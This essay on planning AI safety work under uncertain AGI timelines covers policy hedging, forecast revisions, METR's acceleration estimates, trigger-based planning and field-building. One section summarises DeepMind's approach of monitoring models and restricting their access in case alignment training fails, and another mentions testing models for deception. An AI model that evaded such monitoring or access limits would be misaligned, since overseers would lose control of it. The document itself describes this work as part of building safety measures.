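The opposing argument is that heavy precaution has downsides that are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and get in the way of defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any amount of spending, because another million dollars might always prevent some further catastrophe.

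The argument depends on comparing regrets, and the comparison can go either way. In the foundation's table, the training programme's regret if AI is early is 8, while the testing team's regret if AI is late is 12, so playing safe is the larger potential mistake. Someone who wants a particular precaution therefore has to show that its downsides are small compared with the harm it might prevent. That is easy for a small government team that tests new models and much harder for a strict licensing system covering every developer.

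Sarma and colleagues would begin with investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a quite different technology. For a government, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, and the researchers ask decision-makers to say openly which ones. The researchers then match three policy areas to different kinds of evidence.

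| Policy area | What should prompt action | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous ability, even if the model is not yet on sale | Assume the shorter plausible timelines, and arrange to test models before release |
| Innovation and competitiveness | No particular forecast | Keep funding research, training and computing infrastructure steadily |
| Jobs and the economy | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Build the capacity for better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits |

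In the first row, the argument from unequal costs holds for security, because building a testing system too early does much less harm than meeting a dangerous ability without one. In the last row, waiting for evidence is reasonable only because the preparation comes first. A government can't create a retraining system in the month when unemployment jumps, and passing the necessary laws can take years.

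This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about dates, but the recommended investments are less robust than they sound. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of these preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so they recommend starting at once and putting quick measures first. The innovation row also depends on a disputed view of what is good, whatever the timing. Someone who wants to slow AI development, as Elmore does, would not regard steady support for it as good on every date.

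### A safety plan that can start at any time

AI companies face a similar choice when they decide which safety methods to develop. Some methods might eventually offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Others are rougher and rely on experiment but could be ready sooner. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind makes this trade-off. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but think developers could plausibly build it by 2030.

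They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put into practice quickly if necessary, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies train and run models today. Some are meant to train a model to do what its developers intend. Others, such as monitoring the model and restricting what it can access, are meant to limit the damage if that training fails.

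In the foundation's terms, this strategy is mostly robust to the arrival date. A monitoring system that works on current models is useful if AGI arrives next year, and engineers can keep improving it if AGI takes ten more years. The strategy is much less robust to the kind of AI that arrives. If AGI arrives late and from a new method, measures built for today's training process may not carry over. Shah and colleagues also assume that AI abilities will not make large sudden jumps unless inputs such as computing power and research effort jump similarly. They need this assumption because they plan to test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

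The approach also leaves some work undone, such as slower theoretical research. That may be the right choice for a company that could be building AGI by 2030, but it would be a poor choice for the whole field. If every safety researcher made the same trade-off, nobody would be working on the stronger guarantees that there would be time to find if AGI arrived late.

### Is the AI safety field hedging or betting?

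In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord defines hedging as putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He suspects that the field has already leaned too far towards early arrival, but he wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He compares an official who picks a comfortable late date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

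He thinks people already working on AI risk, by contrast, hedge strongly and may have gone further and begun to bet on early arrival. He bases this on seeing many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He is not sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

If a year of work does three times as much good when AI arrives early, early arrival should receive more effort than its probability alone suggests. Extra effort on short timelines therefore doesn't by itself show that people are betting, or even giving up expected value. The extra effort is a mistake only when it exceeds what the difference in leverage justifies, so Ord's suspicion is partly a claim about leverage and partly about how people spend their time.

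Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has nearly the opposite impression. He thinks the field does too little work that produces results soon, even by the standards of someone who expects AGI to take a long time. Most AI safety policy work, he says, is research. Ideally, that research would have ten or twenty years to produce a consensus, which advocates could then turn into law. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three AI governance researchers for every advocate. But he says he has not seriously tried to measure how much work goes into each activity. Research can also be quick, as when a researcher writes a briefing for next month's hearing.

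Both impressions could be accurate, because Ord describes what people call for, while Dickens describes the jobs people hold and the work funders support. People in a field can talk constantly about 2028 while most of them work on projects that will take until 2035.

Better evidence is surprisingly hard to find:

- Fifty-nine people who attended a 2026 summit for leaders in the field answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later tended to want fewer. This suggests that timelines affect priorities, but the survey asked where additional resources should go, not where existing ones were going.
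- Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) maps the field by research topic, using public information. It estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. It does not sort the research by the arrival date at which it would be most useful.
- The essay *Have we already lost*, from early 2026, argues that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, after adjusting for skill. If so, the field has bet heavily on one of today's leading companies, which is a better bet if AGI arrives soon. But the essay gives no count. It goes on to claim that the safety community barely exists independently of Anthropic, which one commenter called an exaggeration because many safety organisations are not part of the company.

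Nobody appears to have counted how much of the field's effort is aimed at each possible AGI arrival date, though Delaney suggests that somebody should. Anyone doing the count would need to ask the people running each project when they expect it to have most of its effect and how useful it would be if AGI came earlier or later. Even then, a testing team that would be equally useful whenever AGI arrives would have to be counted under every date.

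Until someone does this, people should be wary of their impressions of what their colleagues believe. In an older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. A researcher who believed this might have moved to long-term work to balance a bet on short timelines that their colleagues were not making.

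### The right mix for a field

Even a perfect count would not be enough for each person to decide what to do. In a talk to effective altruists, Cotton-Barratt (2017) divided the possible arrival dates into four periods and described the work that suited each.

| Arrival, counted from 2017 | Work that suits it |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Help from people who already have relevant skills or influence; no time for a new degree |
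| 10 to 25 years | Careers, networks, institutions and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 years | Solid foundations for those fields, with less concern for speed |
| More than 60 years | Broad institutions that help later generations make good decisions |

The first period has only months left, and a student today would be preparing for the second. Cotton-Barratt thought most reasonable people gave advanced AI some chance of arriving in each period. But he advised against choosing only work that seemed good for all of them, because people may notice the best opportunities only when thinking about a particular period. Someone who takes very early arrival seriously might ask officials what help they need this month, which would not occur to someone looking for generally useful projects.

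He therefore wanted the field to have a portfolio of projects, most of them each designed mainly for one scenario. This differs from the RAND study's answer, but the two are compatible. A government department has to serve the public whenever AI arrives, so it needs some capacity that is useful for any arrival date. A field of several thousand people can cover the same dates by having different people prepare for each.

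The main reason to spread the work is diminishing returns. On one of the models in his 2015 paper, an extra person's value is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem. Let *w* be a scenario's importance, meaning its probability multiplied by how much the work would matter there before allowing for crowding, and let *n* be the number of people preparing for it. One more person is then worth *w*/*n*, and the field has the right mix when

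$$\frac{w_{early}}{n_{early}} = \frac{w_{late}}{n_{late}}$$

If early arrival has 60% of the importance and late arrival has 40%, a field of 100 people should divide 60 to 40 between the two scenarios rather than all work on early arrival.

| People on early and late arrival | Value of one more person on early | Value of one more person on late |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 1 |
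| 80 and 20 | 0.75 | 2 |

If 80 people are preparing for early arrival and 20 for late arrival, the next recruit would do nearly three times as much good preparing for late arrival as for early arrival, even though she agrees with everyone else that early arrival matters more. Cotton-Barratt therefore asks people to consider how the field's current mix of work differs from the ideal one, as well as which scenario matters most.

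People also differ in what they do well. Suppose a senior official could do 10 units of good by preparing for early arrival or 8 by preparing for late arrival, while a student could do 1 or 4. The official is better at both, but she can do only one. If she prepares for early arrival and the student for late, they achieve 14 units between them, compared with 9 if they swap. Economists call this comparative advantage, and for an individual it can easily outweigh the numbers in the table. Cotton-Barratt concluded in 2015 that preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival were close enough in value that an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

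### When everyone reads the same forecast

The same table shows how a field can divide its people badly even when every member reasons well. Suppose late arrival used to have 60% of the importance and the field had divided its 100 people correctly, with 40 on early arrival and 60 on late. A new forecast then reverses the weights. Each of the 60 people preparing for late arrival can see that switching would raise the value of her work from 0.67 to 1.5. That is correct for the first person to switch, but the field needs only 20 of them to move. If 40 move, that is too many, and if all 60 move, nobody is left to prepare for a scenario that still has 40% of the importance.

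This happens because each person treats everybody else's work as fixed. It is less likely if people move gradually and tell one another what they are doing, and if those best suited to urgent work go first. A shared forecast can help, as long as people also share their plans. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady rate. Chip companies turned it into a common schedule for their research and investment.

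They also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and respond to similar incentives, so their mistakes may be correlated. A commenter on the 2026 summit survey similarly complained that the organisers had invited people who already largely agreed and given them memos by central figures in the same group. Someone involved in the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If a whole field follows one forecast and it is wrong, nobody will have prepared for what actually happens, which is worse than the same number of people making separate mistakes.

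### Who should do the hedging

In the comments on *AGI Timelines in Governance* (Campos and Ace, 2022), Campos suggested that large funders plan for the whole range of dates while each individual plans for a single year. This makes practical sense because a funder can divide a budget among twenty projects much more easily than a researcher can divide her week among twenty scenarios. A funder also sees many plans at once, so it can notice if most applicants assume AGI by 2029 and look for some who don't. But the proposal works only if individuals choose different years. If everyone picks the median of the latest forecast, the funder will find nobody to fund who is preparing for the other scenarios.

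The reader who had objected to single-date timelines also gave the unilateralist's curse as a reason to be wary of high-risk projects. The curse is that when many people could each take the same risky action, the one who most overestimates its benefits is most likely to go ahead. Campos still thought that funders were often too cautious, even from the whole field's point of view.

Which of them is right depends on who bears the loss if the project fails. If a funder backs imperfect founders and their organisation closes, the funder loses some money and the founders lose two years. Cotton-Barratt's example of a bad gamble is telling everybody that AI is definitely coming in five years. If it takes 25, people will remember the false alarm when the danger is real, and they will be less willing to listen to those who prepared for the later date. A specialist can reasonably ignore arrival dates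 that would make her work useless, but she still needs to consider those on which it would do harm.

A funder can also be cautious overall while taking risks on individual projects. It can support several projects that will each probably fail and still have a good chance that one succeeds, provided they fail for different reasons. Ten risky projects that all need AGI to arrive before 2030 do not give the funder that protection.

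## Changing plans as forecasts move

The foundation that chose between training, emergency plans and a testing team treated its choice as final. In practice, somebody reviews most plans after a year or two, and a funder that has learned more by then can move its money. How easily it can do so affects what it should start on now.

Option value is the value of keeping a later choice open. Switching costs are the expenses and losses from changing plans, such as severance pay, retraining, lost contacts and months without output.

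### Starting with the urgent work

Delaney argues that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline plan is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for early AGI has years to build a new strategy if it arrives late, but someone who prepares for late AGI may have only months if it arrives early.

In this example with invented values, a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives early. She can spend the next two years on urgent work or on slow work, and then think again.

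| Plan | AI early (40%) | AI late (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work, no switching | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Slow work, no switching | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Urgent work, then slow work if AI is late | 6 | 8 | **7.2** |
| Slow work, then urgent work if AI is early | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

She should start with the urgent work because she can switch later, though the slow work would be the better choice if she could never switch. The option to switch adds 2.4 units to the urgent plan and only 0.4 to the slow one, because a person who discovers that AI is about to arrive has little time left to act on it.

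Delaney makes an exception for work that needs many consecutive years, such as community building, because nobody can rush it at the end. In the table, slow work that starts two years late is worth 8 units instead of 10. If that figure fell below about 6.7, she should start the slow work at once. A community that grows by 25% a year and starts two years late is only 64% as large at every later date, which would reduce the 10 units to 6.4. At 10% growth it would be 83% as large, so the urgent work could still come first.

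The option to change plans is also worth nothing to someone who never uses it. If AGI still looks two or three years away at every review, she will choose urgent work every time and never begin the slow work. She can guard against this by deciding now what evidence would make her switch, and by what date she would need to see it.

### Four forecasts in one year

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts three times in 2026, which makes it a good test of how much a planner should react. An earlier change had gone in the other direction, toward a later date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing its scenario.

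| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median, automated coder | Lifland's median, automated coder | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New models and faster progress on long coding tasks |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue |
| November | No new median, but a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, is likely in 2027 | The same | METR's report on Anthropic |

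*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to new data and partly to a different reading of the data. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. So roughly a third of the shift in his forecast came from his judgement about what an automated coder requires.

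In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had hardly changed and had become slightly shorter. That fairly describes Lifland's median, but Kokotajlo's went from about 22 months away to 15. A planner who had followed Kokotajlo's forecast would have lost about a third of her remaining time.

The November change was the largest. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until 2030. The methods Lifland and colleagues used for the new forecast gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group was forecasting with a model that had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up from AI. It tried to work out why but reached no strong conclusion.

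### How strong was the METR evidence?

The estimate that moved the November forecasts comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team's estimate of a doubling applies to well-defined tasks, and the team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

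The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. She works for METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up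 in software, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she guesses that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but her range is wide and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Not everyone accepted that AI caused the acceleration. In a note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after the report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may have come from adopting the same training method later. If so, it would be a one-time increase in the rate of improvement, and forecasts that expect the acceleration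 to feed on itself would give dates that are too early. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI matters most now are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, accepted part of the argument in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more likely that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. On that view, the deadline for a technical researcher moved a long way in November, and somewhat further than the deadline for someone who writes for voters or ministers.

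In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people shocked by the report had not been paying attention. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In a later post, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

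### What constant replanning costs

An organisation that always ran the longest training programme it could finish before Kokotajlo's median forecast would start 2026 with a three-year programme. It would switch to a two-year programme in April, a one-year programme in August, and a shorter one in November. If each redesign took three months, by 10 November the organisation would have taught for about four and a half months out of more than ten and completed no programme.

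An organisation that changed its plans after each revision has gained something, because every revision in 2026 moved in the same direction and its plans moved the right way. But it could have had most of that gain by switching once. An organisation that had gone straight to projects of a year or less in April would have redesigned its plans only once and would now be well into work it could finish by mid-2027. An organisation that followed Lifland's medians would have kept its three-year programme until November without reconsidering it, so the choice of forecaster mattered more than reacting to each revision.

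A revision to an earlier date gives the organisation no reason to expect another. If a forecaster could tell that his next revision would be earlier, he should make it now. Forecasts can also move later, as one did from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out.

A simple calculation shows when switching pays. Suppose a new plan produces good at a rate that is a fraction *g* higher than the old one, switching stops all work for *c* months, and work counts only until AI arrives in *T* months. Switching is better when

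$$(1+g)(T-c) > T, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad T > \frac{c(1+g)}{g}$$

| How much better the new plan is | Months that must remain, if switching takes three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33 |
| 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 6 |

As AI gets closer, there is less time to make up for the disruption of changing plans, so a small improvement no longer justifies a switch. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast put AI's arrival 15 months away. A planner who treated that date as a firm deadline should have switched only to a plan more than 25% better than her current one. News that AI is closer makes people most anxious to replan, but it also raises the standard a new plan has to meet. A plan that would produce nothing before AI arrives is still worth replacing, since almost any work that finishes in time is better.

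### The same date, two years later

Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) in December 2024. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In November 2026 he wrote a sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026). The timeline in the second title is two years shorter, but nearly two years had passed, so both titles imply that AGI would arrive in late 2027.

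| When he gave the date | Median for AGI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | About 13 months |

He moved his date later in an edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and progress had affected the real world less than he expected. The METR report then led him to return to his original date. Someone who treated the February date as a deadline could have started a three-year degree and expected to finish most of a year before it. By November, the same degree would have ended more than a year after his median date.

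Most of the new urgency comes from the passing of time. In 2024 Jurkovic told readers to "speedrun everything" by applying directly for the job they wanted instead of first collecting credentials, and by planning year by year. Now he looks for results within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that people without technical skills press AI companies to pause or greatly slow development, or lobby California's government to require it. Technical people outside the companies could measure AI progress and investigate incidents to provide evidence to support a pause.

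But the passage of time cannot explain all of the change. In 2024 he left the AI safety community off his list of important players because he expected outsiders without money, connections or reputation to have little influence. In his scenario, the US government takes control of the leading companies in late 2026, through something close to nationalisation. That has not happened, which probably helps explain why he now looks to the companies themselves and to California.

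Jurkovic believes that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months. He hasn't counted them, but his impression fits Dickens's view that the field does too little quick work. His median for superintelligence is early 2028, so a project that pays off then needs to be about twice as good as an immediate one. Many slow projects will fail that test, but that doesn't mean everyone should leave them, particularly since California's legislators can only meet so many lobbyists. His stronger argument is that, in a substantial share of possible futures, only a slowdown within a year prevents catastrophe.

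Some readers of the 2024 post had never accepted its early date. One offered to bet that superintelligence, as the forecasting website Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by mid-2029. Mid-2029 was Jurkovic's median at the time, allowing for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. He declined for the moment, partly because he could not be sure that money would matter or that anyone would honour the bet after superintelligence. The reader then proposed an even bet of $10,000 with the deadline moved to the end of 2029, six months after Jurkovic's median. Another reader asked whether the outcome was already settled if AGI was so close. Jurkovic answered that research and policy could still absorb many more people, and that each person matters more when few people are doing the work.

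### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A planner can avoid both reacting to every forecast and ignoring them all by setting a trigger in advance. A trigger has three parts: an observation anyone can check, the change that will follow, and a date on which someone will check. Jurkovic's advice on lobbying the federal government is nearly a trigger. He recommends lobbying if there is an incident in the next six months about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

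Forecasters can also decide in advance how new evidence would change their beliefs. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 conversation, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each put numbers on how far particular milestones would move their dates. All three agreed they would expect AGI substantially sooner if AI became much better at transferring skills, for example by learning one type of video game and then very quickly picking up another. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder to explain the evidence away when it comes.

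Suppose a training programme can either teach beginners, who need three years to become useful safety researchers, or run a ten-week course for experienced engineers. Let *p* be the probability that a superhuman AI researcher arrives within those three years. One intake of beginners is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), and one intake of engineers is worth 5 whatever happens. Switching courses in either direction subtracts 1 from the value.

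Without a switching cost, the programme should switch to engineers when *p* rises above 50%. With the switching cost, it should switch only when 5 − 1 is more than 10 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 60%. Once it has switched, it should return to beginners only when *p* falls below 40%. Between 40% and 60%, it should keep running whichever course it is already running, even if the forecast moves from 45% to 55% and back.

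The band between the thresholds is narrower if the new course will run for several intakes. Over four intakes, the switching cost is 0.25 per intake, so the thresholds become 52.5% and 47.5%. But a programme that expects AI to make its work obsolete soon cannot count on running the course that long.

Nobody can observe *p*, so the programme needs events that would push its estimate across the band. It might write down the following in December 2026:

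| Observation | Change | Review date |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that AI alone speeds up progress at least 1.5 times at two leading companies | Admit only engineers for September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Fewer than a third of recent graduates find research jobs within six months | Halve the next intake of beginners | 1 June 2027 |
| Two successive assessments put the speed-up from AI below 1.3 | Reopen the beginners' course | 1 March 2028 |

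The March dates come before the programme sends out offers, when a change of plan disrupts applicants very little. Requiring evidence from two companies guards against the possibility, raised by nostalgebraist, that one company is only catching up. The last row meets Mowshowitz's test for any plan made now, which is that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without superintelligence.

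### How triggers fail

Anthropic had a trigger of this kind, and people disagreed about whether it had been met. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report that same week, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

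A difference between 1.97 and 2 should not decide anything important. The words "or expects" are a bigger problem, because they let a forecast set off the trigger, not just a measurement. The training programme's first trigger has a similar weakness, since the same data on Anthropic give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The programme should specify the method as well as the number, choose who will judge the result, and say what it will do if the result is unclear, such as offering half the places to beginners.

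Some measurements are too imprecise to use. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. If a plan had been set to change at 24 hours, no one could have told whether the model had reached that threshold. Staff surveys are no better. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An April survey of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, while Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was twice as fast.

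Clear evidence can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but METR published it in November, almost four months later. A programme that waited for the review and then took three months to redesign its course would have been almost seven months behind the models. One remedy is to require less evidence for cheap, reversible steps than for steps that are costly or hard to reverse. The estimate of 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 documentation, published six weeks before METR's review, would have been enough to justify drafting the engineers' course or delaying a long lease. Cancelling the beginners' course could wait for the stronger evidence.

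Finally, a plan can fail because the organisation is unable to carry out the change. An excellent teacher of 19-year-olds may be a poor teacher of senior engineers, and a funder may have restricted its grant to beginners. The programme could train two of its staff on the new course this winter and ask the funder now for permission to change the intake. Both steps take effort even if the trigger never fires, but they keep the change possible. Jurkovic's federal plan would also need preparation, because an organisation that starts looking for a lobbyist after a major incident will probably still be interviewing candidates when Congress holds its hearings.

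## Community building and the growth of a field

Running a student group, a conference or a training course does little for AI safety directly, and its results come later, through the people who join. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues that this is often a better use of a talented person's time than direct work. She works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, where her team funds such projects. She starts from the multiplier argument. If you spend some of your time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life, you almost double your lifetime impact. AI timelines matter here because the friend may have only a few years to do that work if advanced AI arrives soon.

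### When recruiting beats doing the work

Suppose a researcher can give up one year of her own work to recruit *k* people (unrelated to the earlier *k* for late work). Each recruit needs *r* years of training and is then as productive as she is. Advanced AI arrives at the end of year *T*, after which nobody's work counts.

If she never recruits, she does *T* years of work. If she spends the first year recruiting, she does *T* − 1 years herself and her recruits add *k*(*T* − 1 − *r*), or nothing if AI arrives before they finish training. Recruiting is better when

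$$k(T - 1 - r) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad T > 1 + r + \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.4, so that five years of recruiting would add two people to the field. She then needs AI to be more than five and a half years away. Her forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival in year 2, 25% in year 5 and 25% in year 15.

| AI arrives | Probability | Years of work her recruits add | Years of her own work lost |
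|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Year 5 | 25% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Year 15 | 25% | 4.8 | 1 |
| **Expected** | | **1.4** | **1** |

If she planned for either her median date or year 5, she would not recruit. Recruiting still has the higher expected value, because there is a one-in-four chance that AI arrives late and her recruits get twelve years of work. That chance accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 years.

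The result may therefore not hold if she thinks her field has less leverage when AI comes late. If she gives the year-15 future one third of its weight, as Levin does for his latest period, the recruits' contribution falls to 0.6 and the value of the year she gives up falls to 0.83, so recruiting becomes the worse choice. It would be the better choice again if she could recruit more than about 0.56 people a year or train them in less than about eight months.

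### How many people a year of effort adds

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Of these, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, were named by 11%.

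Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses in these figures. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves, and people who knew who was asking may have been quicker to think of projects that Coefficient Giving funds. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Only 2% named MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS was very new then and is now one of the team's largest grantees.

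*k* is also hard to estimate because the survey covered only people in the field or close to it. It can't be used to estimate how many others attended the same groups and conferences but chose other careers, or how many hours the organisers put in. People who name an influence might also have done the same work without it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker whom Bergal quotes, thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer, another AI governance grantmaker, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier. Others describe larger effects. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded to test AI models for deception, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Bergal acknowledges having selected these cases.

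Bringing someone into the field six months earlier adds half a year of work rather than a whole career. That is much less than the gain in the multiplier argument, but short timelines reduce it less. The half-year is worth the same whether AI arrives in year 4 or year 15, as long as the person would have joined before then. An organiser who spends a year helping three people join six months earlier adds a year and a half of work, which is more than the year she gave up.

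80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review from 2026, has the most favourable numbers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. BlueDot has a team of seven. Even if all seven had been there for five years, that would be about three careers per year of staff time, seven times the *k* in the example. But the 10% is an assumption that nobody has measured. At 1.4%, the result would be 0.4 careers per year of staff time, the same as *k*. The calculation also leaves out volunteers and money.

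Student groups report more modest results. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) accepted more than 150 people into its introductory courses in the 2025–26 academic year and placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and jobs, which it calls an outlier. About half of the technical students dropped out. In a more demanding programme, about 40 people worked through a technical curriculum with little supervision. Only two kept working with the group, and the organisers closed the programme. If the organisers' evenings added up to five full-time years, and a quarter of the 15 would otherwise have done something else, then *k* is 0.75, though this counts several people who went into fellowships and so were still in training. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia whose organisers had hoped to get one to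 three students excited and drew more than 50 participants. They could not tell how much they had changed anybody's career, and from limited evidence they called the effect "significant but not huge".

Some recruits may do harm. One reader of Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to spread concern about AI risk, and that capacity building has probably been strongly net negative if one counts them. Bergal replied that anyone who blames outreach for those companies should also credit it for the movement concerned about catastrophic risk. Without either, she thinks, the world would be facing the same dangers more blindly. She also expects any such effect to be much smaller from now on, because so many other people and so much money are already advancing AI. Another commenter reported that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every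 one who works on making AI more capable. If each alum working on capabilities cancelled out one working in safety, *k* would fall by only an eighth. But the objection concerns a few founders with enormous influence, so an average over hundreds of alumni doesn't really answer it.

### How soon recruits are useful

A reader asked Bergal whether short timelines are a reason to prefer direct work. She thought they count somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students. But she said that other people often start doing useful work very soon after getting engaged, and that even some university students take less than a year. She concluded that most capacity building still looks very good even on very short timelines. Someone else added that high-school students sometimes take less than a year too.

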